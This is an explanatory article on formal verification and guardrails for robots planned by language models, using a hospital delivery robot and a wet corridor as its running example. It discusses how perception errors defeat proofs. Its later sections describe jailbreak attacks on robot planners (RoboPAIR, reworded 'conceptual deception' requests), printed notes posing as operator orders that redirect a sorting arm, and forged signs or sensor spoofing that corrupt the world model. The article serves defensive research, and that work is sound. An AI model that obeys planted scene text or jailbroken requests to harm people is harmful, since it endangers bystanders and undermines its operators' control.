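# Formal safety constraints for language-model-planned robots when perception may be deceived

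## What a formal guarantee for a robot is a guarantee about

Formal verification, which began with computer hardware and software, uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. Roboticists write a rule, such as "never enter a region with a wet floor", in a precise language, and an algorithm either proves that a plan keeps the rule or finds a step that breaks it. The algorithm relies on a description of the world that comes from the robot's perception, which includes its cameras and other sensors and the software that turns their signals into statements about places and objects. If perception is wrong, through ordinary error or because someone has arranged the scene to mislead it, the robot can still drive onto the wet floor even though the proof is valid.

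### How a language model plans for a robot

A person gives the robot an instruction in ordinary words, such as "take this to the pharmacy". The robot's software uses sensor data to update a world model, a stored description of the objects, regions, hazards and people around the robot. A language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, receives the instruction and part of this description and produces a sequence of skills. A skill is a routine the robot can already carry out, such as driving to a named place or grasping an object. Separate controllers or learned action models turn each skill into motor commands.

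Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, works this way. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers declare navigation functions and lower-level action models as tools, which the model calls in the order a task needs. In their demonstration, it directs Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to fetch a snack on request. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids use in safety-critical work and lists healthcare as an example, so a hospital could not simply use the model to direct its delivery robots.

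Many planners already include some checking. In *MoMaStage* (2026), a method for indoor robots with arms, a vision-language model proposes a sequence of skills, and a program then checks each skill's preconditions against where the robot would be and what its grippers would hold. A sequence can still fail even if each skill can follow the one before it, because a robot that has filled both grippers cannot pick up a third object. When a check fails, the model repairs the faulty part and the program checks the plan again. This process establishes that the robot can carry out the plan, but not whether it should.

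Putting safety rules in a language model's prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, notes that the probability a language model assigns to an output is no proof that the output preserves the user's meaning. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, had GPT-4 plan 20 household tasks in a simulator under one to five safety rules. With the rules only in the prompt, the average safety rate (the share of runs that broke no rule) was 56% in each of two sets of tests. When a separate module compared every proposed action with expert-checked formal rules and rejected any action that broke one, the rate was 100% in both. On a physical Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the rates were 34% and 100%, and the planner with the rules only in its prompt never kept them all once there were more than five.

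GPT-4 is now an old model, and Hansen and Xu report large gains in following safety instructions. A better model breaks rules less often, but its record is still only statistical evidence, whereas the separate module offers a proof that holds under certain conditions. Yang and colleagues say the module catches every violation in advance if it has "perfect truth value functions and transition model", meaning that it always has the correct facts and correctly predicts what each action will do. In the simulated tests, its facts were correct because it read the locations and states of objects directly from the simulator. The 100% result therefore measures how well the module enforces rules when its facts are correct.

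### Rules over time

Those rules were written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are either true or false, such as "the robot is in the lab". A labelling function L takes a state x and returns the set L(x) of atomic propositions that hold in it. As the robot moves and its surroundings change, these sets form a sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, called a trace. Every trace either satisfies or violates a given LTL formula.

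Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definitions. The formula G φ ("always φ") holds at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later one. F φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ holds now or at some later step. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that. Formulas can also use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, which matters a great deal when a robot fails to notice something.

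Some formulas forbid something, such as "Always stay off the wet floor." If a robot violates one of these, it does so at a definite step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) define safety formulas by this property in *SafeTap*, a system that corrects unsafe commands to a walking robot. Other formulas require something, such as "Eventually reach the pharmacy." No finite stretch of behaviour can violate this formula, because the robot might still arrive, so a monitor watching the robot can never report a violation. A useful specification normally contains both types, since a robot that stands in the ward forever would obey the prohibition but never reach the pharmacy.

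To check a plan, a program first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one set at a time and updates its state after each. A simple prohibition needs only two states, "unbroken" and "broken", and the automaton can never leave "broken". A planner can combine this automaton with a graph of the robot's possible moves and search the result for a route that never enters "broken". If the search covers the whole graph and finds none, no such route exists in the model. This result depends entirely on the graph's labels, because the automaton receives no information from the actual floor.

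### The hospital robot

In this example, a robot carries returned medicines from a hospital ward to the pharmacy, P. It can take corridor C, which is short and has a wet floor, or corridor D, which is long and dry. Staff must clear the pharmacy before the robot goes in. The atomic propositions are in(C), in(D) and in(P) for the robot's location, wet(C), wet(D) and wet(P) for the floors, and clear(P) for the clearance. Two safety rules apply.

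R1: always, if a region is wet, the robot is not in it.

G [ (wet(C) → ¬in(C)) ∧ (wet(D) → ¬in(D)) ∧ (wet(P) → ¬in(P)) ]

R2: always, if the robot is in the pharmacy, the pharmacy is cleared for entry.

G [ in(P) → clear(P) ]

The delivery is the formula F in(P). Both rules are prohibitions, but R1 allows the robot in unless there is a report of water, while R2 allows it in only if there is a report of clearance. Rewriting R2 with "until", as ¬in(P) U clear(P), would keep the robot out only until the first clearance. If staff withdrew the clearance while the robot was inside, the robot would violate R2 but not the "until" version.

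Now suppose that perception misses the water in corridor C, perhaps because the film is thin and the lighting poor, or because someone has put up a sign marking the floor as dry. The true trace is the sequence of facts that held in the world, and the perceived trace is the sequence that perception reported.

| Step | Where the robot is | True trace | Perceived trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ward | wet(C) | (no propositions) |
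| 1 | Junction of the corridors | wet(C) | (no propositions) |
| 2 | Corridor C | in(C), wet(C), clear(P) | in(C), clear(P) |
| 3 | Pharmacy | in(P), wet(C), clear(P) | in(P), clear(P) |

After step 3 the robot stays where it is and the last row repeats forever, so the traces are infinite, as LTL requires. The two columns differ only in wet(C). At step 2 of the true trace, wet(C) and in(C) both hold, so wet(C) → ¬in(C) is false and R1 is broken. At step 2 of the perceived trace, wet(C) is absent, so the implication is true because its "if" part is false. The implication is also true at every other step, so the perceived trace satisfies R1. It also satisfies R2 and completes the delivery. A checker that reads the perceived trace will therefore pass this plan, and that result is correct under the checker's definitions.

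The missing label also affects which plan the checker receives. When the world model contains wet(C), a planner that looks for the shortest permitted route rejects corridor C and takes D. If the label is missing, both routes satisfy the rules, so the planner chooses C, the dangerous route, because it is shorter.

### Where the labels come from

In the textbook definition, the labelling function takes the robot's actual state as input, but a working robot has to compute the labels from what it has sensed. *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, 2020) uses a labelling function that takes the robot's position and a probability distribution over possible maps, which the robot updates from its camera and object detector. One of the paper's propositions is true when the map gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the robot is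 within distance r of some object of a given class, such as a person or a pole, where the user picks δ and r. A mission to reach a person without hitting a pole is then a formula about the map's probabilities. How reliably a plan that satisfies the formula avoids real poles depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

Most specifications don't show this step. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) cites the proposition "horizontal Intruder Distance > 250", which stands for the output of a perception module, although it reads like a fact about the world. The formula doesn't account for errors in the module's distance estimate. The hospital rules have the same gap, since in(C) depends on the robot's estimate of its own position and wet(C) depends on its reading of the floor. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic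 Specifications* (2026) separates these two kinds of information in its notation. Each set in the trace combines the labels of the robot's region with a separate set of facts about the environment, such as whether a door is open, and an error in either part makes the trace wrong.

### "Always" in continuous motion

LTL describes behaviour in discrete steps. For the continuous motion of a robot's wheels, engineers can enforce an "always" rule with a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is non-negative exactly when the state x is safe. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) identifies safety with invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. For a round wet patch with centre c and radius r, one can take h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r². The controller may use only motor inputs that keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing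 function with α(0) = 0. This hardly restricts the robot far from the water, but at the edge h is zero and may not fall further. With r = 1 metre, α(h) = h and a robot that can set its velocity directly, the top speed straight towards the patch is 0.75 metres per second at 2 metres from the centre, and just under 0.1 at 1.1 metres. But c and r also come from perception. If perception places the patch a metre to one side of the real water, the controller will keep the robot out of the wrong circle and may let it drive into the water.

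### Three statements that sound alike

When someone says that a robot's plan is verified safe, they may mean any of the following:

- The plan satisfies the rule on the perceived trace.
- The plan satisfies the rule on the true trace.
- The rule captures what people mean by safe.

An algorithm can prove the statement about the perceived trace. Quartey notes that a plan that is correct by construction is correct only relative to its specification, grounding and action model. Grounding ties the words of a rule to particular objects and places, so that "the pharmacy" refers to the right door. The action model describes what each skill will do, and it fails when, for example, the wheels slip. The table shows a plan that is safe on the perceived trace but unsafe on the true one. The reverse also happens. If perception reported water in corridor D when the floor there was dry, a trip through D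 would break R1 on the perceived trace but not on the true one, and the robot would refuse the trip needlessly.

Even with perfect perception, a formula may not capture what people mean by a rule. R1, for example, places no limit on driving through broken glass in a dry corridor. Small slips in notation can also change a rule completely. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must avoid an epoxy floor, but their formula is ¬G epoxy, "it is not the case that the robot is always on epoxy". A robot can satisfy that by leaving the epoxy floor for a moment. The rule they describe in words is G ¬epoxy, "the robot is never on epoxy". Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of error when a language model translated English rules into LTL. Without an expert check of the translation, their module's safety rate was 84% in one set of tests and 94% in the other, compared with 100% with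 the check.

The gap between the perceived and the true trace predates language-model planners. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) chose to verify the perceived trace. Instead of "always, nothing bad happens" (G ¬bad), they check "always, the agent believes that nothing bad happens" (G B ¬bad), where B marks what the control program holds to be true. This approach avoids modelling the whole physical world and lets the checker run through every combination of incoming reports, including false ones. The result also bears on whether the software would decide as a human operator would with the same information. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". That is a fair standard for judging a decision-maker, but the hospital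 also wants to know whether the robot will stay off the wet floor, which the check does not establish.

The formula G B ¬bad is stricter than their gloss of it, which is that the agent never believes that something bad happens. The formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad happens, so a robot with no information about corridor C satisfies the gloss but not the formula. As Quartey explains, planners commonly keep a list of what is true and treat everything absent from it as false. This erases the difference, because "perception found no water" and "perception did not look" leave the same blank entry. In the table, that blank is enough to satisfy R1.

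If the perceived and true traces agree, at every step, on each proposition in the formula, then either both satisfy it or neither does, so a proof about the perceived trace carries over to the true one. This condition is sufficient, but often stronger than a given rule needs. The traces in the table disagree about wet(C) at every step, but only the disagreement at step 2, when the robot is in the corridor, changes the verdict on R1. The proof cannot establish that the traces agree, because that depends on cameras, classifiers and wet vinyl. Agreement has to be supported by testing or stated explicitly as an assumption.

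## How guardrails turn perceived facts into enforced rules

A guardrail is a component outside the planner that checks or replaces proposed plans or actions. The main reason to keep the two separate is that talking the planner into a dangerous plan doesn't change the guardrail's rules. But a guardrail also needs facts to apply its rules to, and those facts usually come from the same cameras, laser sensors and maps the planner uses.

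Yang and colleagues built an early guardrail for language-model planners, a module with expert-checked formulas that they called a "safety chip". When it rejected an action, it sent the planner an explanation, and the planner tried again. On the Spot robot, the facts came from a previously scanned map of an area with 23 objects and landmarks. This design suits places that have already been mapped and hazards that have already been listed. It is less suited to a hospital, where new spills, trolleys and visitors appear all day.

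### RoboGuard: rules written from the map

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed RoboGuard, a guardrail that writes new formulas as the robot discovers its surroundings. Before the robot starts, a designer supplies general rules in English and a description of the robot. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The description lists the commands available to the planner, including goto, which drives the robot to a region, and inspect, which drives it to an object and asks a vision-language model a question about that object.

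While the robot works, its mapping software keeps the world model as a semantic graph, a network of labelled points. Each point is either a region the robot can drive to or an object, such as a person, chair or door. A link between two regions means the robot can travel between them, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region.

RoboGuard converts the graph into JSON, a plain-text data format, and sends it to a language model that Ravichandran and colleagues call the "root-of-trust" model. This model, GPT-4o in their tests, never receives the user's prompts. It reasons through each English rule in turn and writes LTL formulas that apply the rule to the current map. RoboGuard then joins the formulas with ∧ into one formula, φ_safe.

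Each atomic proposition in φ_safe is a command applied to something on the map. If the map has two regions and the robot has only the goto command, the only propositions are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). Suppose the hospital robot's map contains an object called water_1 that is linked to corridor_C. Under the rule about hazardous areas, the guard model should write G ¬goto(corridor_C), which means "never issue the command to go to corridor C".

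R1 has the form "if the corridor is wet, stay out", so a checker has to look up wet(C) at every step. RoboGuard's formula is an unconditional ban with no proposition about water, because the guard model has already read the map and classified the corridor as hazardous. If the map shows no water, nothing in it prompts the guard model to write the ban, and φ_safe may not mention corridor C at all.

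A program next translates φ_safe into an automaton and feeds it the planner's commands one at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, RoboGuard passes the plan on unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard discards the plan and returns φ_safe as the specification for the robot to follow. When φ_safe contains only prohibitions, the robot satisfies it by staying in place.

By the time the automaton runs, perception has already done its work. On the Jackal, the small wheeled robot in the physical tests, facts entered the map in four places:

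- **Position.** One program estimated where the robot was. An error here could attach the water to corridor D, so that the guard model bans the dry corridor and leaves the wet one open.
- **Regions and links.** Another program estimated which ground the robot could cross, and so determined which regions the map contained.
- **Objects.** An object detector supplied the people, furniture and other objects. A thin film of water is a hard case, since it has to reach the map as an object or as part of some description before the guard model can act on it.
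- **Inspections.** The inspect command can return updates to the graph, so an answer from the vision-language model can become part of the map.

### What Theorem III.2 proves

RoboGuard's control synthesis module contains the automaton check and the fallback. In Theorem III.2, Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this module "will always provide a safe control plan", where safe means "as determined by the safety specifications φ_safe". This holds for every plan the planner might propose.

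This is a strong guarantee against a corrupted planner. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a language model into ignoring its safety training, and even a fully jailbroken planner cannot get a plan that violates φ_safe past the check. However, the theorem does not cover how φ_safe is produced. If the guard model wrote no formulas, every plan would count as safe under the theorem. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that real safety depends on how well φ_safe matches the designer's understanding of what is safe in context. It also depends on how accurately the map represents the building.

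Banning a command may also fail to keep the robot out of a place. In the experiments, goto searches for the most efficient route to its destination, but the automaton checks only the commands. A plan with the single command goto(pharmacy) therefore satisfies G ¬goto(corridor_C), even if the route goes through corridor C. A designer could prevent this by applying the same bans to the path search or by making the planner name every region along the route. R1 avoids the problem because its proposition in(C) refers to the robot's location.

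### How RoboGuard performed

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviours: detonating a bomb near people, blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a dangerous area, spying on a person and driving into a person. They wrote ten versions of the request for each behaviour and ran all 70 in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor environments, for 210 trials per attack. The environments were maps built by a real robot, which the researchers randomised by adding and removing regions and objects.

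The unguarded planner refused almost all plain requests for harmful behaviour. The researchers then used RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until the target model complies. With these prompts, the unguarded planner produced the harmful behaviour in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

They also let RoboPAIR attack the guarded robot directly and adapt to its responses, with different amounts of inside information.

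| What the attacker could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Whether RoboGuard accepted the plan | 2.5% |
| The decision and the map | 2.9% |
| The decision and RoboGuard's rules, formulas and reasoning | 3.8% |
| All of these | 5.2% |

In every row, the attacker could change only the prompt. An attacker with access to the map could read it, and was advised to look for regions that RoboGuard had not flagged, but could not add or delete objects or rename corridors. The simulated map was also the only environment, so the guard model always worked from correct facts. The percentages therefore measure how often it failed to derive the right rules from a true map. In some trials, this required recognising that a hammer could serve as a weapon. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of attacks from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments.

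The tests on the physical Jackal did involve real perception, because the robot built its map from its own camera and laser sensor as it drove. RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests against the unguarded planner and with none against RoboGuard. If the requests are treated as independent, RoboGuard's true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The attackers again used only prompts and did not alter the scene.

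The rules depend on what the robot detects. In one Jackal run, the planner received an instruction to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so the guard model wrote no constraints and RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found a person and added them to the map, the guard model wrote a formula that kept the robot away, and RoboGuard blocked the collision. Letting the robot explore first is sensible if the detector works, because the robot has to move to find people. But if the detector misses the person, the guard model never writes the formula, and Theorem III.2 still holds. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate world model as a requirement, and say that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures that only safeguards on perception can address.

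Other researchers have since found higher failure rates. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard with a newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, on 90 generated scenes. RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 81.11% to 31.11%, but conceptual deception, an attack that rewords a harmful request to sound ordinary, succeeded 94.44% of the time with or without RoboGuard. Yeke and colleagues noticed that words such as "boiling" or "violently" could be lost when RoboGuard translated a request into robot commands. Its automaton reads only those commands, so it cannot detect a danger they leave out. RoboGuard also needs a map and a set of rules, which the other defence in the benchmark does not, and the researchers describe their attempt to supply them as a best effort. That set-up may explain some of the difference from the original results.

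Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, ran 70 attacks based on the original requests and measured a success rate of 5.71%, or 10% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's rules and decisions. They attributed every harmful plan that RoboGuard allowed to an incorrect formula. In one test, the instruction would have left an oven running with its door open, and the guard model generated G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven off. Better language models may make fewer such mistakes, but they would not help when an object is missing from the map, because a model cannot infer that water is present from JSON text that does not mention it.

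### Text that reaches the guard model through the map

Hiding the user's prompts from the guard model blocks one route for malicious instructions, but the map is also text, and parts of it can come from the scene. According to RoboGuard's instructions to the guard model, some regions have meaningful names, such as driveway_10. If the mapping software names a region after a door sign, or the inspect command returns the words on a notice, whoever wrote the sign or notice has written part of the guard model's input. A notice reading "floor dry, safe for robots" could reach the guard model as a description of corridor C, alongside the detector's labels.

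Ravichandran and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference from the design. *RIPA* (2026) provides related evidence from robots without such a guardrail. False laser-sensor readings reached a robot's controlling language model through its system prompt, the standing instructions that developers normally write, and the attack worked every time. Whether a misleading map entry would deceive a guard model probably depends on how the map formats it. An attacker has much more room to mislead the model with a free-text description than with an object class from a fixed list of detector labels.

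### SafeTap: rules fixed before the robot moves

Rodríguez and Sánchez designed SafeTap for a four-legged robot. People write all of SafeTap's rules in advance, rather than having a language model write them at run time. An algorithm then uses these temporal-logic rules to build a shield, a guardrail that corrects an action only when the rules would otherwise be broken.

The shield reads and writes short strings of bits. A 17-bit string encodes an action, including which feet touch the ground, the type of gait, a speed from 0 to 15, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. A 20-bit string encodes the environment. Two bits give the terrain as flat, rocky, slippery or soft, and the rest cover slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery level and external disturbances. A typical rule limits the robot's speed on slippery ground:

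G (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

The robot repeats this cycle 50 times a second. Its sensors supply the environment string. A person or a planning model gives a command in words, such as "trot slowly and turn left", and a language model translates the command into an action string. The shield looks up the combination of its current state and the two strings, then either passes the action or replaces it. The lookup takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

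Perception enters SafeTap through the 20 environment bits at every step. Unlike in RoboGuard, the rule exists even if nobody notices a hazard, but it restricts the robot only when the terrain bits are set to "slippery". The encoding has no value for "unknown", so a sensor that cannot tell wet vinyl from dry still has to report one of the four terrains.

The algorithm builds the shield by treating the rules as a game between the environment and the robot. At each turn the environment chooses a reading and the robot responds with an action, and the robot wins if it keeps the rules forever. For prohibitions, one standard method first removes every state in which some reading would leave the robot without a permitted action. It then repeatedly removes every state from which the environment could force the robot into a removed one, until there are none left to remove. If the starting state remains,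 the robot can always keep the rules, and the remaining states and actions make up the shield.

This calculation lets the shield restrict the robot before a hazard appears. Suppose the robot can slow down by at most four speed levels per step, and the terrain can turn slippery at any moment, which lowers the speed limit to 3. A robot moving at speed 8 could only slow to 4 in time, so the shield must cap the robot's speed at 7 even on flat ground.

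Rodríguez and Sánchez tested SafeTap on four simulated robots in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. They compared robots with and without the shield, using three ways of giving commands.

| Source of commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A planning model | 560 | 0 |
| A planning model that received explanations of unsafe actions | 356 | 0 |

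Each figure covers 480,000 steps, so even the unshielded robots broke a rule only about once per thousand steps. The simulator supplied the terrain, slope and other readings directly, so the shield always had accurate information. Under those conditions the mathematics guarantees zero violations, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the shield correctly. In a separate test with strange commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield reduced the average speed level from 10.95 to 7.08.

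### Every possible reading is not the same as a false reading

Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the environment in their game as "adversarial but bounded", meaning that at each step it may choose any values that the 20 bits can express. The proof does not cover protection against an adversary who tampers with the sensors, although the description is easy to read that way.

Let e be the sequence of environment readings, w the sequence of true environments, a the sequence of actions the robot carries out, and φ the rules. The proof shows that the perceived trace (e, a) satisfies φ for every possible e. The robot's owner wants the true trace (w, a) to satisfy φ, but the proof doesn't cover that trace.

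The table applies this to the robot that can slow down by four levels per step. In each row, the planner requests the highest speed the shield allows.

| True terrain | Reported terrain | Speed | Rule on the reported terrain | Rule on the true terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | 7 | Kept | Kept |
| Slippery | Slippery | 3 | Kept | Kept |
| Flat | Slippery | 3 | Kept | Kept |
| Slippery | Flat | 7 | Kept | Broken |

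In the game, the adversary can turn flat ground slippery without warning, and the shield can handle this. But the game treats the sensor reading as the actual ground, so the adversary cannot make the ground slippery while the sensor reports "flat". A false reading of "flat" is therefore treated as real flat ground, which the proof already covers, and the shield's response, speed 7, is correct within the game.

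To guard against false readings, the shield would have to meet a stricter condition and choose an action that keeps the rule for every terrain that could have produced the reading. If any terrain could produce any reading, the robot could never exceed speed 3, and the terrain sensor would be useless. A shield that tolerates deception but still lets the robot work therefore needs some limit on how far readings can depart from the truth. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, derive such a limit from labelled examples of a perception system's mistakes, so their guarantee allows for a rate of perception errors. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave perception uncertainty to future work.

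Some rules in this style restrict the environment as well as the robot. For example, Rodríguez and Sánchez give a rule that the slope may change by at most two units from one step to the next. If a proof relies on this assumption, a forged reading that jumps from 10 to 0 violates it, and the guarantee no longer applies. But an attacker can satisfy the assumption by forging readings that fall by two units per step, as readings from a real hillside might. At 50 steps a second, the forged readings get from 10 to 0 in a tenth of a second.

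### One map for planner and guardrail

In the RoboGuard experiments, the planner and the guard model read the same semantic graph. In SafeTap, the planner and the shield receive the same sensor readings. Sharing inputs is practical because a formula that bans goto(corridor_C) can block a plan only if the formula and the plan use corridor_C for the same place. Two separate maps would need some way to match their names.

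The drawback is that one error can disable both. When the map omits the water in corridor C, the planner chooses C because it is shorter, and the guardrail allows the choice because it has no reason to object. To see how much this matters, take a day when corridor C really is wet and define three probabilities:

- m is the probability that the map misses the water.
- p is the probability that the planner proposes corridor C even though the map shows the water.
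- g is the probability that the guardrail passes such a plan.

If the planner always takes corridor C when the map shows it dry, and the guardrail then always agrees, the probability that the robot drives into the water is

m + (1 − m) · p · g

With invented values of m = 0.05 and p = 0.2, a robot without a guardrail (g = 1) drives into the water 24% of the time. A guardrail that passes one bad plan in fifty (g = 0.02) reduces this to about 5.4%, and a perfect guardrail reduces it to 5%. The remaining 5% comes entirely from errors in the map. A second guardrail that used the same map would not lower it, but a moisture sensor near the wheels could, if it did not tend to fail in the same conditions as the camera.

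The tests of RoboGuard and SafeTap measured large improvements in p · g, the part of the formula that concerns bad plans and missed violations. A hospital should want those improvements, but the tests provide little evidence about m, the term that an attacker who can arrange the scene targets.

### What later systems do about the map

Several 2026 projects build on these guardrails or address the same weakness. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends combining safety chips and language-model guardrails with checks on the state of the world, so that the rules are applied to trustworthy facts. Most of the new systems improve other parts of the process.

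Taheri and colleagues focus on wrong formulas. Their system, RuleGraph, replaces RoboGuard's single step of writing formulas with five language-model agents that write rules in English, split up the instruction, set a safe goal, plan and verify. In their tests, no attack succeeded against it, even when the attacker could see its internal decisions. The agents can catch one another's reasoning errors, but all five take the description of the world as given, even if it omits the water.

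Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, observe that earlier mapping methods treat the map "as trustworthy once built". Their own system uses a language model to score each instruction before planning for ambiguity, references to things that do not exist and contradictions with the map, such as a request to visit a refrigerator in a bedroom. The system rejected 96.67% of the contradictory instructions in their benchmark. The benchmark does not model perception errors, which can make a correct instruction look invalid. If the detector has overlooked a piano, for example, an instruction to go to the piano appears to refer to something that does not exist.

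*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera reads a printed notice that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The route to 103 is physically safe, so a guardrail that checks only for safety may approve it. In AuthGuard-R, an operator digitally signs the mission, and every value is labeled with its source. Text from the camera can be used to describe the surroundings but never to change the destination. In 240 trials with two language models, the planners followed an injected change to the mission 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions.

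In the wet-floor case, the protection depends on the mission the operator signed. If the mission permits only corridor D, AuthGuard-R will reject a command to enter corridor C, regardless of any notice about the floor. If the mission permits both corridors, choosing between them is a safety question, which AuthGuard-R leaves to a separate check with its own source of facts. A "camera" label records where a value came from, but Chepuri and Srivastava state that it does not establish whether the value is correct.

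Their proofs also assume that the robot's state estimator, the software that tracks facts such as its current position, is trustworthy, and they exclude attacks on the sensors it relies on. In their example, the robot is in Room 103 but its localisation software reports Room 101, so a correct check can approve an action in the wrong room.

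## How text and false signs in a scene change what a robot believes

A person can mislead the hospital robot without access to its software, because the robot relies on what it senses as it drives. A printed notice, a wrong name on a door or a light shone into a sensor can change its plan. For a guardrail, the important distinction is whether the deception changes the planner's goals or the facts in the world model.

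### Three routes of deception

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the earliest point at which the robot's information becomes untrustworthy. If someone puts up a sign and the robot reads it correctly, the failure is in how much authority the robot gives the words. If someone interferes with the light, sound or laser returns that reach the sensors, the observation itself is wrong.

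Scene text, meaning any writing in the robot's field of view, can also make a vision model mislabel an object, which is called a typographic attack. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Goh and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that text laid over an image could override how CLIP, a model that matches images with words, classified the picture. Liu and colleagues' scheme puts typographic attacks in the same class as signs that the robot obeys, because the camera works properly in both cases. A guardrail needs to distinguish the two, because a robot that obeys a sign can still have a correct world model, whereas a typographic attack puts a false label into the world model.

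| Route | Hospital example | What becomes false | Can a guardrail still catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced authority: a command | A notice orders robots through corridor C | Nothing; the planner's intent changes | Yes, if the new plan breaks a rule |
| Misplaced authority: a statement | A notice says that staff have cleared the pharmacy | A permission or a hazard | Only with another source for that fact |
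| Typographic attack | A false name makes the storeroom door look like the pharmacy's | A label, and through it a location or a hazard | Only with another source for the label |
| Sensor attack | Interference shifts the robot's position estimate or hides the water | A location or a hazard | Only with another source for the reading |

A notice can act as a command or as a statement, depending on which part of the software receives its words. If they reach only the planner, it may propose entering corridor C while the robot's map still contains wet(C), and a check of R1 will reject the plan. If the mapping software records "floor dry" as an observation, wet(C) is removed from the map and the check no longer rejects the plan. R2 has the same weakness if the robot learns about clearance from a sign on the pharmacy door, because a forged sign then makes the robot treat clear(P) as true.

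A false label can also make a robot misidentify a room even when its coordinates are correct. In the storeroom example, the robot knows its exact position but grounds the word "pharmacy" in the wrong room, so every rule that mentions P now applies to the storeroom.

Attacks on a robot's sensors don't have to use text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, cite earlier work in which dirty patterns on a road misled lane-keeping software and false laser signals added points to a vehicle's picture of its surroundings. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of the 58 attack studies they collected involved corrupted observations, a category that includes printed patterns that confuse vision models. They consider the evidence from real environments weaker than the digital evidence, because an attack has to keep working as distance, lighting and viewpoint change. The effects of a successful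 attack can grow, however, because a wrong observation leads to a wrong movement, which changes what the robot sees next.

### Notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon and colleagues tested whether a printed note could redirect a robot arm sorting plastic fruit and vegetables. Fruit belonged in a blue basket, vegetables in a green one and everything else in a red one. A vision-language model received one overhead photograph and a command, and returned the item to pick, the basket to use and a brief explanation.

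The researchers prepared 20 misleading notes and one harmless note, and photographed each in three table layouts. They paired every photograph with three versions of the command: one named only the basket, another named the basket and the item, and the third gave the whole sorting rule. They ran each combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. The arm never moved, so the results describe plans, not physical actions.

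| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, command named the basket | 19.2% | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Command named the item and the basket | 30.0% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| Command stated the whole rule | 31.8% | 41.2% | 7.0% |
| All commands | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Trials in which the model mentioned the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Success rate when it mentioned the note | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |

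The harmless note never caused the kind of error the attacks were meant to cause, so the misleading notes worked because of their content. Notes that resembled ordinary labels never succeeded either. Notes written to look like orders from an operator or a safety system succeeded most often, in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

More detailed instructions did not protect the two weaker models. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule never worked unless the operator's command had also stated a rule. When it had, they succeeded in 38% of Gemini's trials. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating the rule gave the note something to overwrite. This is another reason to keep safety rules outside the prompt, where a note cannot overwrite them.

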